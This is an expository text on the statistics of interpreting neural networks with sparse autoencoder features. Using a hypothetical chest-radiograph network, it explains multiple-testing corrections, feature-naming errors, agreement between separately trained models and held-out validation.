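A single probe, chosen in advance, that guesses at random has about a 2% chance of classifying 15 or more of 20 statements correctly. Researchers who try 50 such probes should expect about one to do so by luck. Screening the features of an SAE creates far more opportunities for lucky results. According to *DECODE* (2026), which describes a tool for diagnosing faulty feature descriptions, SAEs typically learn between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and researchers often inspect only about a hundred of them by hand.

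Suppose the SAE for the radiograph network has 16,384 features, of which 100 really are related to later heart failure. Researchers test every feature at a threshold of 0.05. The tests have 80% power, meaning they detect a real relation 80% of the time.

| | Related to heart failure | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Features tested | 100 | 16,284 |
| Pass the test | 80 | 814 |
| Fail the test | 20 | 15,470 |

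The researchers would report 894 findings, and 91% of them would be false, even though every test worked as it should. A threshold of 0.05 limits the share of unrelated features that pass, but the share of findings that are false also depends on how rare real relations are. If 8,000 of the features were related to heart failure, the same tests would give 6,400 true findings and 419 false ones, so only 6% of the findings would be false.

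### Two error rates and two corrections

Let *R* be the number of findings and *V* the number of false ones among them. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of making even one false finding, and the false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false findings:

FWER = P(*V* ≥ 1)

FDR = E[*V*/*R*], counting *V*/*R* as 0 when there are no findings.

If no feature is related to the outcome, every finding is false and the false discovery rate (FDR) equals the family-wise error rate. Otherwise the FDR is usually lower. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed the FDR for situations in which one error does not invalidate the overall conclusion. One of their examples, screening chemicals for possible drugs, is similar to screening SAE features because researchers in both cases want many candidates without too many false leads to follow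 up.

The Bonferroni correction controls the FWER by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, *m*. The chance of a false finding is then at most *m* × 0.05/*m* = 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR at a chosen level *q*. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest rank *i* for which

*i*-th smallest p-value ≤ *i* × *q*/*m*,

and keep the features ranked 1 to *i*. The reasoning is that a threshold of *t* lets through at most about *m* × *t* unrelated features. If *i* features pass in total, the estimated false share is *mt*/*i*, which is no more than *q* when *t* ≤ *iq*/*m*.

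Here are both corrections at 5% for ten p-values:

| Rank | p-value | No correction (limit 0.05) | Benjamini–Hochberg (limit in brackets) | Bonferroni (limit 0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | Keep | Keep (0.005) | Keep |
| 2 | 0.004 | Keep | Keep (0.010) | Keep |
| 3 | 0.012 | Keep | Keep (0.015) | Drop |
| 4 | 0.019 | Keep | Keep (0.020) | Drop |
| 5 | 0.026 | Keep | Drop (0.025) | Drop |
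| 6 | 0.041 | Keep | Drop (0.030) | Drop |
| 7 | 0.09 | Drop | Drop (0.035) | Drop |
| 8 | 0.21 | Drop | Drop (0.040) | Drop |
| 9 | 0.45 | Drop | Drop (0.045) | Drop |
| 10 | 0.80 | Drop | Drop (0.050) | Drop |

Researchers keep six features without a correction, four with Benjamini–Hochberg, and two with Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps every feature up to the largest rank whose p-value meets its limit, so it can keep a feature whose own p-value misses its limit. If the sixth p-value were 0.029 instead of 0.041, the procedure would keep all six features, including the fifth, whose p-value misses its limit.

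The choice of correction can change a paper's main conclusion. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed a trial of two heart attack treatments in 421 patients. The trial's investigators had reported a substantially lower death rate with one of the treatments. The p-value for deaths was 0.0095, the fourth smallest of 15 comparisons, which is above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033 but below the Benjamini–Hochberg limit of 0.013.

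Both corrections reduce power. For the radiograph network, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. With two-sided tests based on the normal distribution, a sample that gives 80% power at a threshold of 0.05 would reveal only about 3 of the 100 related features under Bonferroni and about 8 under Benjamini–Hochberg. Restoring 80% power would take roughly 3.9 times as many patients for Bonferroni and 2.6 times as many for Benjamini–Hochberg. With 2.6 times as many patients, the Benjamini–Hochberg list would contain about 80 true findings and 4 false ones, compared with 80 and 814 for uncorrected tests on the original sample.

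### Overlapping and split features

The Bonferroni correction is valid however the tests depend on one another. Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, extended it to tests with a form of positive dependence, where a higher test statistic for an unrelated feature never makes high values elsewhere less likely. For any other dependence, they divide *q* by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*. For the ten p-values above, this sum is 2.93 and only the smallest p-value survives, fewer than with Bonferroni. For 16,384 features, the sum is 10.3.

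SAE features can violate the positive condition, because some pairs can be negatively correlated. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, describe a known problem called absorption that can produce such pairs, in which a general feature such as "math" stays inactive when a more specific one such as "algebra" is active. Such violations probably matter little in practice, since the distributions that do the most damage are unusual.

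Split features, where the SAE divides one concept among several features, cause more trouble. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* gives an extreme example in which all the hypotheses are equivalent, all the nulls are true, and every test gives the same p-value. Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% then returns nothing in 95% of studies and every feature in the other 5%. The FDR is 5%, but in any study with findings, all of them are false. False findings from split features tend to arrive in groups for the same reason.

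Splitting can also make a list look more reliable than it is. If 19 nearly identical features represent the same real lung shadow and a twentieth is a false finding, 5% of the features are false, but the list contains only two distinct claims and one of them is wrong.

Collecting more data can produce more false discoveries. Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025), in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, consider a randomised trial in which researchers record the subjects, for example on video, and test every SAE feature for a difference between treated and untreated subjects. An SAE rarely separates concepts perfectly, so features that mainly represent something else also respond slightly to whatever the treatment changed. They prove that with enough subjects all of these features become significant, even after Bonferroni correction, because the test statistic grows with the square root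 of the sample size while the cutoff stays fixed for a given number of features. For example, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in one of these features would pass the Bonferroni threshold for 16,384 features about half the time with 8,700 subjects, and almost always with four times as many.

These findings are all statistically correct, because the null hypothesis was that the feature does not respond, and each feature does. Mencattini and colleagues therefore proceed in rounds. They keep the significant feature with the largest effect, then retest the others by comparing treated and untreated subjects with similar values of that feature. They repeat this until no remaining feature is significant. They tested the procedure on real images with simulated effects and on a trial that recorded ant behaviour. They leave it to experts to decide whether an effect matters scientifically.

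### Knockoffs

With knockoffs, researchers test whether a feature carries information about the outcome beyond what all the other features carry. *Panning for Gold* (2016) introduced the Model-X version, which requires a model of how the features (*X*) are distributed but no assumption about how the outcome depends on them. It has four steps:

1. A computer generates an artificial copy, or knockoff, of every feature without using the outcomes. The copies must resemble the originals so closely that swapping any set of features with their copies leaves the joint distribution unchanged.
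2. Researchers fit one model that predicts the outcome from the originals and the copies together, and record how much weight it gives to each.
3. For each feature *j*, they calculate *W*ⱼ = |weight of the original| − |weight of the copy|. If the feature adds nothing, the original and the copy are interchangeable, so *W*ⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive.
4. They keep the features with *W*ⱼ ≥ *t*, where *t* is the smallest value for which

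(1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of features with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*.

The number of features with *W* below −*t* estimates how many useless features lie above *t*. If 50 features have a *W* of at least 0.3 and four have −0.3 or less, the ratio is (4 + 1)/50, or 10%.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The outcome was whether each of 4,096 film-review sentences was positive or negative. Estimating the correlations among features reliably takes more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activity. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the procedure selected 129 of them.

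The guarantee behind the 10% holds only if the copies come from the features' true distribution, but Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution with matching correlations. SAE features are not normally distributed, because they are zero on most inputs and positive on the rest. One of the ten top-ranked features was active on only 5.2% of inputs. A normal copy of it would almost never be exactly zero and would often be negative, so it would be easy to tell from the original. Enkhbayar acknowledges the approximation in the abstract but claims in the main text that the FDR is controlled "regardless of the underlying distribution". The 10% is better treated as a target that the procedure may not have met. Enkhbayar could check this by simulating outcomes that depend on a few known features and counting the false selections.

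The results do not establish Enkhbayar's further conclusion that the other 75% of the features "represent noise or spurious correlations". The procedure may have missed some features that carry information about sentiment, and it need not select a feature that nearly duplicates another. The copies are also random, so a second run could select a somewhat different set, and the study used a single random seed.

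### Tests that allow repeated looks

If researchers test a feature by switching it off on one prompt after another and check a conventional p-value as they go, the p-value will eventually fall below 0.05 even if the feature does nothing. Stopping as soon as it does can therefore produce a false discovery.

An e-value avoids this problem. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) defines it as a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so its chance of reaching 20 is then at most 5%. It can be pictured as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 units, however long the game lasts.

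Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, builds such a game for interventions on a model. Let *B*ₜ be the measured effect of run *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the null hypothesis be that the average effect is *μ*. After *n* runs the gambler's capital is

*K*ₙ = (1 + λ₁(*B*₁ − *μ*)) × … × (1 + λₙ(*B*ₙ − *μ*)),

where the gambler chooses each bet λₜ before seeing *B*ₜ. With *μ* = 0.5 and every bet at 0.5, fourteen effects of 1 in a row raise the capital to 1.25¹⁴, or about 23, enough to reject the null hypothesis at 5%. Asiaee used this approach to check a circuit of 13 attention heads (components that move information between words) in GPT-2 small. It took 102 runs to show that patching the circuit restores at least 90% of a certain behaviour on average, compared with 1,875 runs for a simpler method that ignores how much the results vary.

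These tests handle repeated looks at one hypothesis, but researchers who test many features also need to correct for the number of features. Khera does both in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*. Khera calculates an e-value for each feature from runs with and without it, then applies e-BH, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values that works under any dependence between them. With *K* candidates, e-BH keeps the *k* features with the highest e-values, where *k* is the largest number for which all *k* e-values are at least *K*/(*k* × 0.05).

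The test case was a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Khera's procedure kept 6 of 89 candidates, so each of the six had an e-value of at least 297. Published interpretations of five of them fit the task. On artificial data with known answers, the procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs with the false discovery rate limited to 5%, which suggests that it is stricter than necessary.

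Knockoffs based on a normal distribution found nothing among the same 89 candidates, but this is weak evidence against knockoffs. If Khera used the rule in step 4 with *q* = 0.05, the ratio can't fall to 5% unless at least 20 features pass, because its numerator is always at least 1. Knockoffs then could not have returned a list of six, however clear the evidence.

Khera also tests a different null hypothesis from Enkhbayar's, that removing the feature does not change the model's output. Rejecting it for the radiograph network would show that the network uses the shadow feature, but not whether the shadow is related to heart failure.

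### Errors that corrections do not catch

A feature that detects images from portable machines really is associated with later heart failure in the hospital's records, so researchers are right to reject the null hypothesis of no association. Suppose 30 of the 100 related features are of this kind. The Benjamini–Hochberg list of 84 findings would include about 24 of them and 4 chance findings, so a third of the list would be misleading even though the FDR is 5%.

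Researchers can check for confounders they know about. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) proposes a protocol for a physics model. Researchers rank features on one set of events and retest them on another, then check that a feature follows the intended concept and not a correlated nuisance variable before they intervene on the model. This protocol would identify the portable machine as a confounder only if the hospital had recorded which machine took each image.

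An association can also be real without showing what the network does with the feature. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, the features that were poor guides to interventions had already passed a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

A poorly chosen null hypothesis distorts every p-value. Suppose each patient contributes ten nearly identical radiographs, and the researchers shuffle the heart failure labels among images instead of among patients. They will then overstate the number of independent observations tenfold, and the test statistics of unrelated features will have a standard deviation √10, or about 3.2, times as large as under the null model. About 54% of the unrelated features will have p-values below 0.05, and about 14%, or some 2,300 features, will pass even the Bonferroni threshold.

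Null models, including random networks, can also be too easy to beat. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) compared SAE features with artificial control features on a measure of how selectively a feature responds to particular tokens. The real features scored 137 to 187 and the controls 1.0 to 1.2, so the paper acknowledges that the comparison "tests little". Every selected feature also cleared the paper's threshold, but the paper does not count this as a result because the features were selected for clearing it.

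Corrections also cover only the tests that researchers count. A team that tries 12 layers, dictionaries of three sizes and five selections of images runs 180 screens. Even with a Bonferroni correction within each screen, the chance of at least one false finding would be over 99.9% if no feature were related to heart failure and the screens were independent. The chance is lower when the screens overlap, but still far above 5%. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. Correcting for all 2.9 million tests would need a p-value threshold of about 0.000000017. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that controlling the FDR separately in several large families of tests also controls it overall, unless the families contain only true null hypotheses. But this applies only if the team reports all 180 lists, not just the most interesting one.

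Researchers have the same freedom in choosing the settings of an intervention. In one of Asiaee's experiments, a simplified version of a digit-recognition network agreed with the original on 99% of tests when each internal unit had a 10% chance of being swapped between two images, and on 69% when the chance was 50%. A narrow confidence interval around either figure would be correct, but a reader who saw only one figure would get the wrong impression.

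### Errors in naming features

Researchers still have to put a finding into words, and language models now write most of these descriptions. Some are clearly wrong. In *SAGE* (2025), a feature automatically labelled "English negative contractions using 'n't'" did not respond to "won't" or "don't" at all. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a feature whose label described third-person singular verbs responded instead to the word "Hates" in film titles. The examples were selected to show the advantages of each paper's own labelling tool, so they are not evidence of how common such mistakes are.

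In an informal check on a subset of features, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used language models to turn feature descriptions into search patterns, then compared the matches with the features' actual activity. About half of the descriptions were almost perfect. The rest were too broad to varying degrees, covering the inputs that activate the feature but also many that do not.

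*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined 100 explanations that a judging model had scored zero. Poor automatic labels, which served as the reference answers, accounted for 43.5% of these failures, and mistakes by the judge for another 11%. A low score can therefore result from a poor reference label rather than a poor explanation. Because the sample contained only failures, 43.5% is not the share of all labels that are poor.

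Even a carefully chosen name will be too broad if the feature stays inactive on many inputs that closely resemble the ones that activate it. To measure how often this happens, Tian and colleagues gave a language model examples that activate a feature, had it write similar texts, and counted how many of these also activated the feature. The features came from an SAE with about a million features on a different model, Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. Human raters who did not know where the texts came from looked at those that had failed to activate a feature and judged 79% of them indistinguishable from its real examples. The figure was 83% for texts that did activate the feature, so the failures were mostly due to the features and not to the new texts.

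The 6% probably understates the problem. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features but could evaluate only 2,061, because the others were too rare or did not respond reliably to shortened versions of their own examples. Larger SAEs also had lower sensitivity on average, so increasing an SAE's size adds more tests and makes the feature names less dependable.

Some features may not have a simple meaning. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) checked whether the ten tokens that each feature most strongly promotes in the model's output were variants of one concept. On average across layers, about 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed. These percentages depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose, and a feature that fails may still respond to something recognisable in the input. A labelling program that has to describe every feature will also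 produce plausible phrases for the ones without a clear meaning.

Naming errors add to the statistical ones. Of the 84 findings in the radiograph example, 56 remain after removing 4 due to chance and 24 due to portable machines. If only half of the names are exact, as in the informal check on text features, about 28 of the 84 claims are correct as worded. Names for features of medical images may be more or less accurate. Researchers can check by having a radiologist mark the named shadow on new images without seeing the feature's activity, then comparing the marks with that activity.

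## Agreement between separately trained models

A radiologist's marks can confirm that a feature responds to the shadow, but not that the shadow precedes heart failure. Suppose another hospital group trains its own network on its own radiographs, with a different architecture and different random starting weights, and finds the same feature. Each network could have gone wrong in thousands of ways, so they would be unlikely to go wrong in the same way. The match seems to need a common cause, and the most likely one is the disease, which both sets of radiographs record.

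This argument assumes that the networks make their errors independently. Suppose researchers start with a 10% chance that the pattern is real. A network shows the pattern with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.1 if it is not. After one network shows it, the chance that it is real is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08/0.17 = 47%.

If a second network with independent errors also shows it, the chance rises to

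(0.1 × 0.8²) / (0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.1²) = 0.064/0.073 = 88%.

If the second network always repeats the first one's result, as an exact copy would, the chance stays at 47%, and a hundred copies would not change it. Most real cases lie in between. In the next table, the second network still shows a real pattern with probability 0.8, but it is more or less likely to repeat a false one:

| Probability that the second network repeats a false pattern | Chance that a pattern in both is real |
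|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent errors) | 88% |
| 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.8 | 47% |

If a second network is as likely to repeat the first network's false patterns as its real ones, agreement between them is not evidence that a pattern is real. Researchers can't find the probability of a repeated false pattern by testing each network separately. They need cases where they know the truth and can count how often the networks make the same mistake.

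### Shared mistakes in language models

Separately trained models can make the same mistakes on exam questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In another collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies and architectures.

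Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If every model independently chose the most tempting wrong option 75% of the time and the other two 12.5% each, two models would agree in 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of cases. The 60% agreement is therefore not proof that the models have a common origin. This makes little difference to the argument from agreement, because a tempting wrong option, like a spurious correlation, leads separate models to the same error. Accurate models may also share some "errors" because the answer key is wrong.

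A majority vote among models does not remove the errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. This comparison somewhat favors the single model, since researchers need the correct answers to know which model is best. Language models also learn from texts that repeat the same human errors, so their agreement is poor evidence on topics that most writers get wrong.

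Shared errors also weaken automatic checks on feature names, in which one language model judges another's descriptions. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

### Universality and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Separately trained networks may still have more truths in common than errors. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah reports that image networks with different architectures and training data develop the same features, and even the same circuits, with the same kinds of neuron connected in the same way. He calls this universality and compares it to the similar anatomies of different animals. Some of these features also resemble ones that neuroscientists have found in brains. CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match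 images with captions, has a neuron that responds to pictures and drawings of Spider-Man and to his written name, much as some neurons in people respond to the actress Halle Berry.

Agreement between a network and a brain is better evidence than agreement between two networks, because brains and networks learn in very different ways. But the Spider-Man neuron is weaker evidence than the features of early vision, since the network and the people it is compared with were exposed to the same popular culture. Researchers can also check by eye that a neuron responds to Spider-Man, which they cannot do for a sign of disease that no doctor knows.

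Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made a broader claim. They proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data, for different purposes, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues feed both the same items, find each item's *k* nearest neighbours in each network's activations, and calculate

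score = average over items of (number of neighbours in common)/*k*.

Huh and colleagues found that among 78 image networks, those that did well on more tasks had more similar activations. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to image networks and the captions to language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its nearest neighbours matched those in the image networks. The highest score was only 0.16, which means that the networks shared between one and two of their 10 nearest neighbours on average. With 1,024 pairs, chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects major differences or strong alignment with some noise.

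Huh and colleagues give three reasons for convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best solution, and networks tend toward simple solutions, larger ones more strongly. The tendency toward simplicity is a problem for the argument from agreement, because an artifact may be simpler to detect than the real condition. If the look of a portable X-ray machine is simpler to detect than early heart failure, large networks would converge on detecting the machine. Huh and colleagues also restrict their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, and accept that a system with one purpose may do better with shortcuts "detached from reality". Many of the networks that scientists want to read, like the one for radiographs, have a single purpose.

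Their mathematical argument covers only an idealised world in which each observation corresponds to exactly one event. Two identical radiographs from patients with different diseases would break this condition.

### How much the networks share

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) later showed that many similarity scores rise with network size even when two networks have nothing in common. In wide networks, which have many activations per layer, unrelated activations overlap more by chance. Deep networks have more pairs of layers, and researchers report only the best match among them, so the reported score also rises by chance (the look-elsewhere effect). Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

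To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption belonged to which image, repeated the whole search many times, and took the score τ that only 5% of the shuffled searches exceeded. The calibrated score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative.

An observed score of 0.40 with a τ of 0.30 therefore becomes 0.14. Across 204 pairs of image and language networks, a common measure that compares all similarities between items at once had a correlation with the language model's ability of 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

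You, Jang and colleagues found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours (*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, 2026). For each network, they linked the activations for all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two networks' trees shared. After calibration, this overlap also grew with the models' ability. When they also required the links' lengths to match, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

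*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports the most damaging result for the hypothesis. When the collection in which the networks could find neighbours grew from 1,024 to 15 million items, the score for an image network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with *k* = 10. In a small collection, both networks may match a car with the only other car. In a large one, the image network's nearest neighbours may be cars in the same pose and the language model's may be cars of the same make. Scores for pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data stayed stable as the collection grew. Agreement between images and text also stayed stable if *k* grew in proportion to the collection, so both kinds of network recognise broad categories.

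Scientists need the least help with broad categories. A network trained on radiographs and one trained on blood tests might both separate old, sick patients from young, healthy ones without sharing any pattern that could serve as a new early sign of disease.

The calibration also can't show whether agreement reflects true world knowledge, because shuffling the captions tests only whether two networks have any relationship at all. A spurious correlation in both sets of training data would pass that test. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects for a similar reason to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

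### Models of matter

Scientific networks are more relevant to microscope AI. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*. On materials similar to their training data, the models that predicted energy more accurately were also more similar to the best model, while weak models differed from it and from one another. Edamadaka and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learn "a common underlying representation of physical reality".

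The study also found agreement that clearly did not reflect knowledge. When the researchers gave unfamiliar molecules to models trained mostly on materials, nearly all the models produced almost the same representation, which held little information. The models agreed because they shared the same failure, so agreement is weak evidence of knowledge unless the networks also predict well on the inputs in question.

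Training data influenced the models more than architecture did. MACE models, for example, differed greatly depending on whether they had trained on small molecules or on materials. Many models of this type learn forces and energies from computer simulations instead of laboratory measurements, so an approximation in the simulations could give even accurate models the same bias.

### Two readings of one network

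Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same network can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. They paired features across the two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the features had similar directions (a cosine of at least 0.7). The two SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 features for Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 30% of their 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the others, and some of these had clear meanings.

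Other SAEs are more stable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature from one SAE had a match in about 75% of the others. Most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The unstable ones contributed little to reconstructing the activations, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. But as a group they spanned much the same subspace of the activations in every SAE, just as two maps of a town can use different axes and still locate every house.

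The difference between the two studies probably comes partly from the choice of network and SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs overlap less and that SAEs of an older type overlap more. Peng and colleagues also matched features across SAEs of different sizes, which shows that much of a dictionary can be stable.

This disagreement doesn't reflect any difference in the world, because the network and its activations stay the same. If an SAE of the second hospital's network lacks the shadow feature, the network may still represent the shadow. At an average reappearance rate of 75%, a single SAE would miss a quarter of the features even in a network identical to the first. Researchers should therefore train several SAEs on each network before concluding that the networks differ. A feature that appears in all 96 SAEs of one network is well established as part of that network's activations,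 but the 96 SAEs are no better evidence about patients than one reliable reading of that network.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Networks can disagree without any of them being inaccurate, because many models can predict equally well, or almost equally well, while relying on different variables. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

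Suppose *x*₁ measures the lung shadow and *x*₂ the width of the heart, each scaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.99 in the hospital's records. The severity of later heart failure is *x*₁ plus noise with a variance of 1. Three models then have almost the same error:

| Model's prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 1.000 |
| ½*x*₁ + ½*x*₂ | 1.005 |
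| *x*₂ | 1.020 |

In a test on 200 patients, chance would typically shift the difference between the first and last models by about 0.02, so researchers could not tell which was better. Someone who examined only the last model would see that it relies on heart width but might wrongly infer that the shadow does not matter.

The disagreement is useful because it shows what researchers cannot determine from the records. They would learn more from patients who have the shadow but a normal heart, or the reverse, than from another thousand patients in whom the two go together. Agreement among ordinary training runs can hide this problem, since networks that share a preference for simple solutions might all use the heart's width if it is easier to detect. Researchers can deliberately look for disagreement by training a network on images with the shadow blanked out. If its error barely rises, accurate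 prediction does not require the shadow. If every network trained without the shadow does clearly worse, the shadow contains information that the rest of the image lacks, at least in those records.

### Which agreement counts most

As with Hacking's two microscopes, agreement is worth most when the two routes to it have little in common:

| What differs | Errors that a comparison can expose | Errors that can remain |
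|---|---|---|
| The SAE's seed | Accidents of one SAE's training | Those of the method, the network and the data |
| The reading method | Assumptions of one method | Those of the network and the data |
| The network's seed or architecture | Accidents of one training run | Those of the shared data |
| The source of the data | Habits of one hospital or laboratory | Biases common to all the sources |
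| The kind of measurement | Faults of one instrument | Biases in who gets measured and what counts as ill |

Agreement between models trained on different data is usually stronger evidence than agreement between models with different architectures, because spurious correlations come from the data. Agreement across different kinds of measurement can be stronger still, but only if the measurements are largely independent. Edamadaka and colleagues found that models given molecules as text strings resembled models given the positions of atoms more closely than image networks resemble language models. For the small molecules they tested, though, the strings contain most of the information in the positions, so the two inputs were less independent than they seemed.

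These comparisons miss any bias that is present in all the data. Suppose people who visit doctors often are more likely to be diagnosed with heart failure because a doctor looks for it. Networks trained on radiographs, blood tests and heart recordings in ten countries could all learn signs of frequent visits, such as traces of earlier treatment. The networks would agree across architectures, hospitals and kinds of measurement, and every reading method could correctly describe the signs they had learned.

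The number of networks cannot make up for this. Suppose there is a 5% chance that, if the shadow pattern is not real, a bias of this kind makes it appear in every network. Starting from a 10% chance that the pattern is real, and assuming in its favour that every network would be certain to show a real pattern, agreement among any number of networks can raise the chance to at most

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 69%.

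If the chance of such a bias were 1%, the limit would be 92%. Learning how doctors made the diagnoses could therefore strengthen the claim more than training another hundred networks.

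## Prediction on held-out data

Testing a prediction on new data can sometimes expose a bias that runs through all the networks' data, whereas adding more networks cannot. Researchers usually report the network's accuracy on held-out data, meaning data they used neither to train the network nor to form the hypothesis. That accuracy is weak evidence that they have correctly interpreted a pattern read out of the network. The radiograph network could predict heart failure well in new patients even if the researchers had misunderstood how it does so.

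The researchers need to test the extracted hypothesis, stated in words that a person can apply without the network. Here, the hypothesis is that people with a faint shadow near the base of the left lung develop heart failure more often than people without it. The radiologist's marks, which the researchers used to check the feature's name, can test this hypothesis too. The researchers compare her marks with which patients developed heart failure, and she must not have seen the patients' later records.

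### From a feature to a hypothesis in words

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, measure how well a concept predicts an outcome by its separation:

*S* = |average outcome when the concept is present − average outcome when it is absent|.

They calculate the same quantity for the SAE feature and prove that, for outcomes between 0 and 1, the two separations differ by at most

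(1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of inputs without the concept and without the feature).

Precision is the share of inputs activating the feature that contain the concept, and recall is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the feature. A feature that predicts the outcome strongly will still do so once it has an accurate name.

The guarantee disappears for weak effects. Suppose the feature is active for 1,000 of 10,000 patients. Of these, 180 develop heart failure (18%), compared with 720 of the other 9,000 (8%), so the separation is 0.10. The radiologist also marks the shadow in 1,000 patients, 900 of whom are the same people. Precision and recall are both 0.9, so the formula allows the separation for the shadow to differ from the separation for the feature by 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, which is more than the whole effect. In the worst case, the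 100 patients with an active feature but no shadow are people whom staff X-rayed in bed, and all of them develop heart failure. That leaves 80 cases among the 900 patients with both. If none of the 100 patients with only the shadow develops heart failure, the rate is 8% with the shadow and 9.1% without it, so the hypothesis is false even though the name fits the feature well.

Scoring the hypothesis without the SAE takes little work. Peng and colleagues describe an evaluation on 113 tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features detected known concepts no better than classifiers built directly on a language model's activations. In another evaluation, asking a language model whether a text contained the concept worked better than using the SAE. They conclude that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts that nobody has specified.

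### Four grades of test

Tests on held-out data differ in how far the new data are from the old:

| Test | What success can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of the same dataset | A spurious correlation that arose by chance | Every bias in how people collected the data |
| Data from another site or period | Spurious correlations peculiar to the first site or period | Biases common to both |
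| Data collected after researchers fixed the hypothesis | Leakage, and a hypothesis adjusted to fit the test | Biases that continue in the new data |
| Forecast that contradicts accepted theory | Known effects that look like a discovery | Biases that the theory does not cover |

With a random split, researchers set aside perhaps a fifth of the patients before they begin. Both parts share the same hospitals, machines and record-keeping, so the printed mark that predicted pneumonia would still predict it in the held-out patients. Data from another hospital can expose such a mark, but not a shortcut that works everywhere, such as a chest tube. Goodfire ran this second kind of test when it checked fragment length on a separate Alzheimer's cohort.

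A prospective test, which collects data after the hypothesis is fixed, keeps researchers from adjusting the hypothesis to fit the data. It can still miss a bias caused by one hospital's practices, because new patients there may be imaged on the same portable machine as before. Old records from another hospital would reveal that bias, so the best design is prospective and uses a new site.

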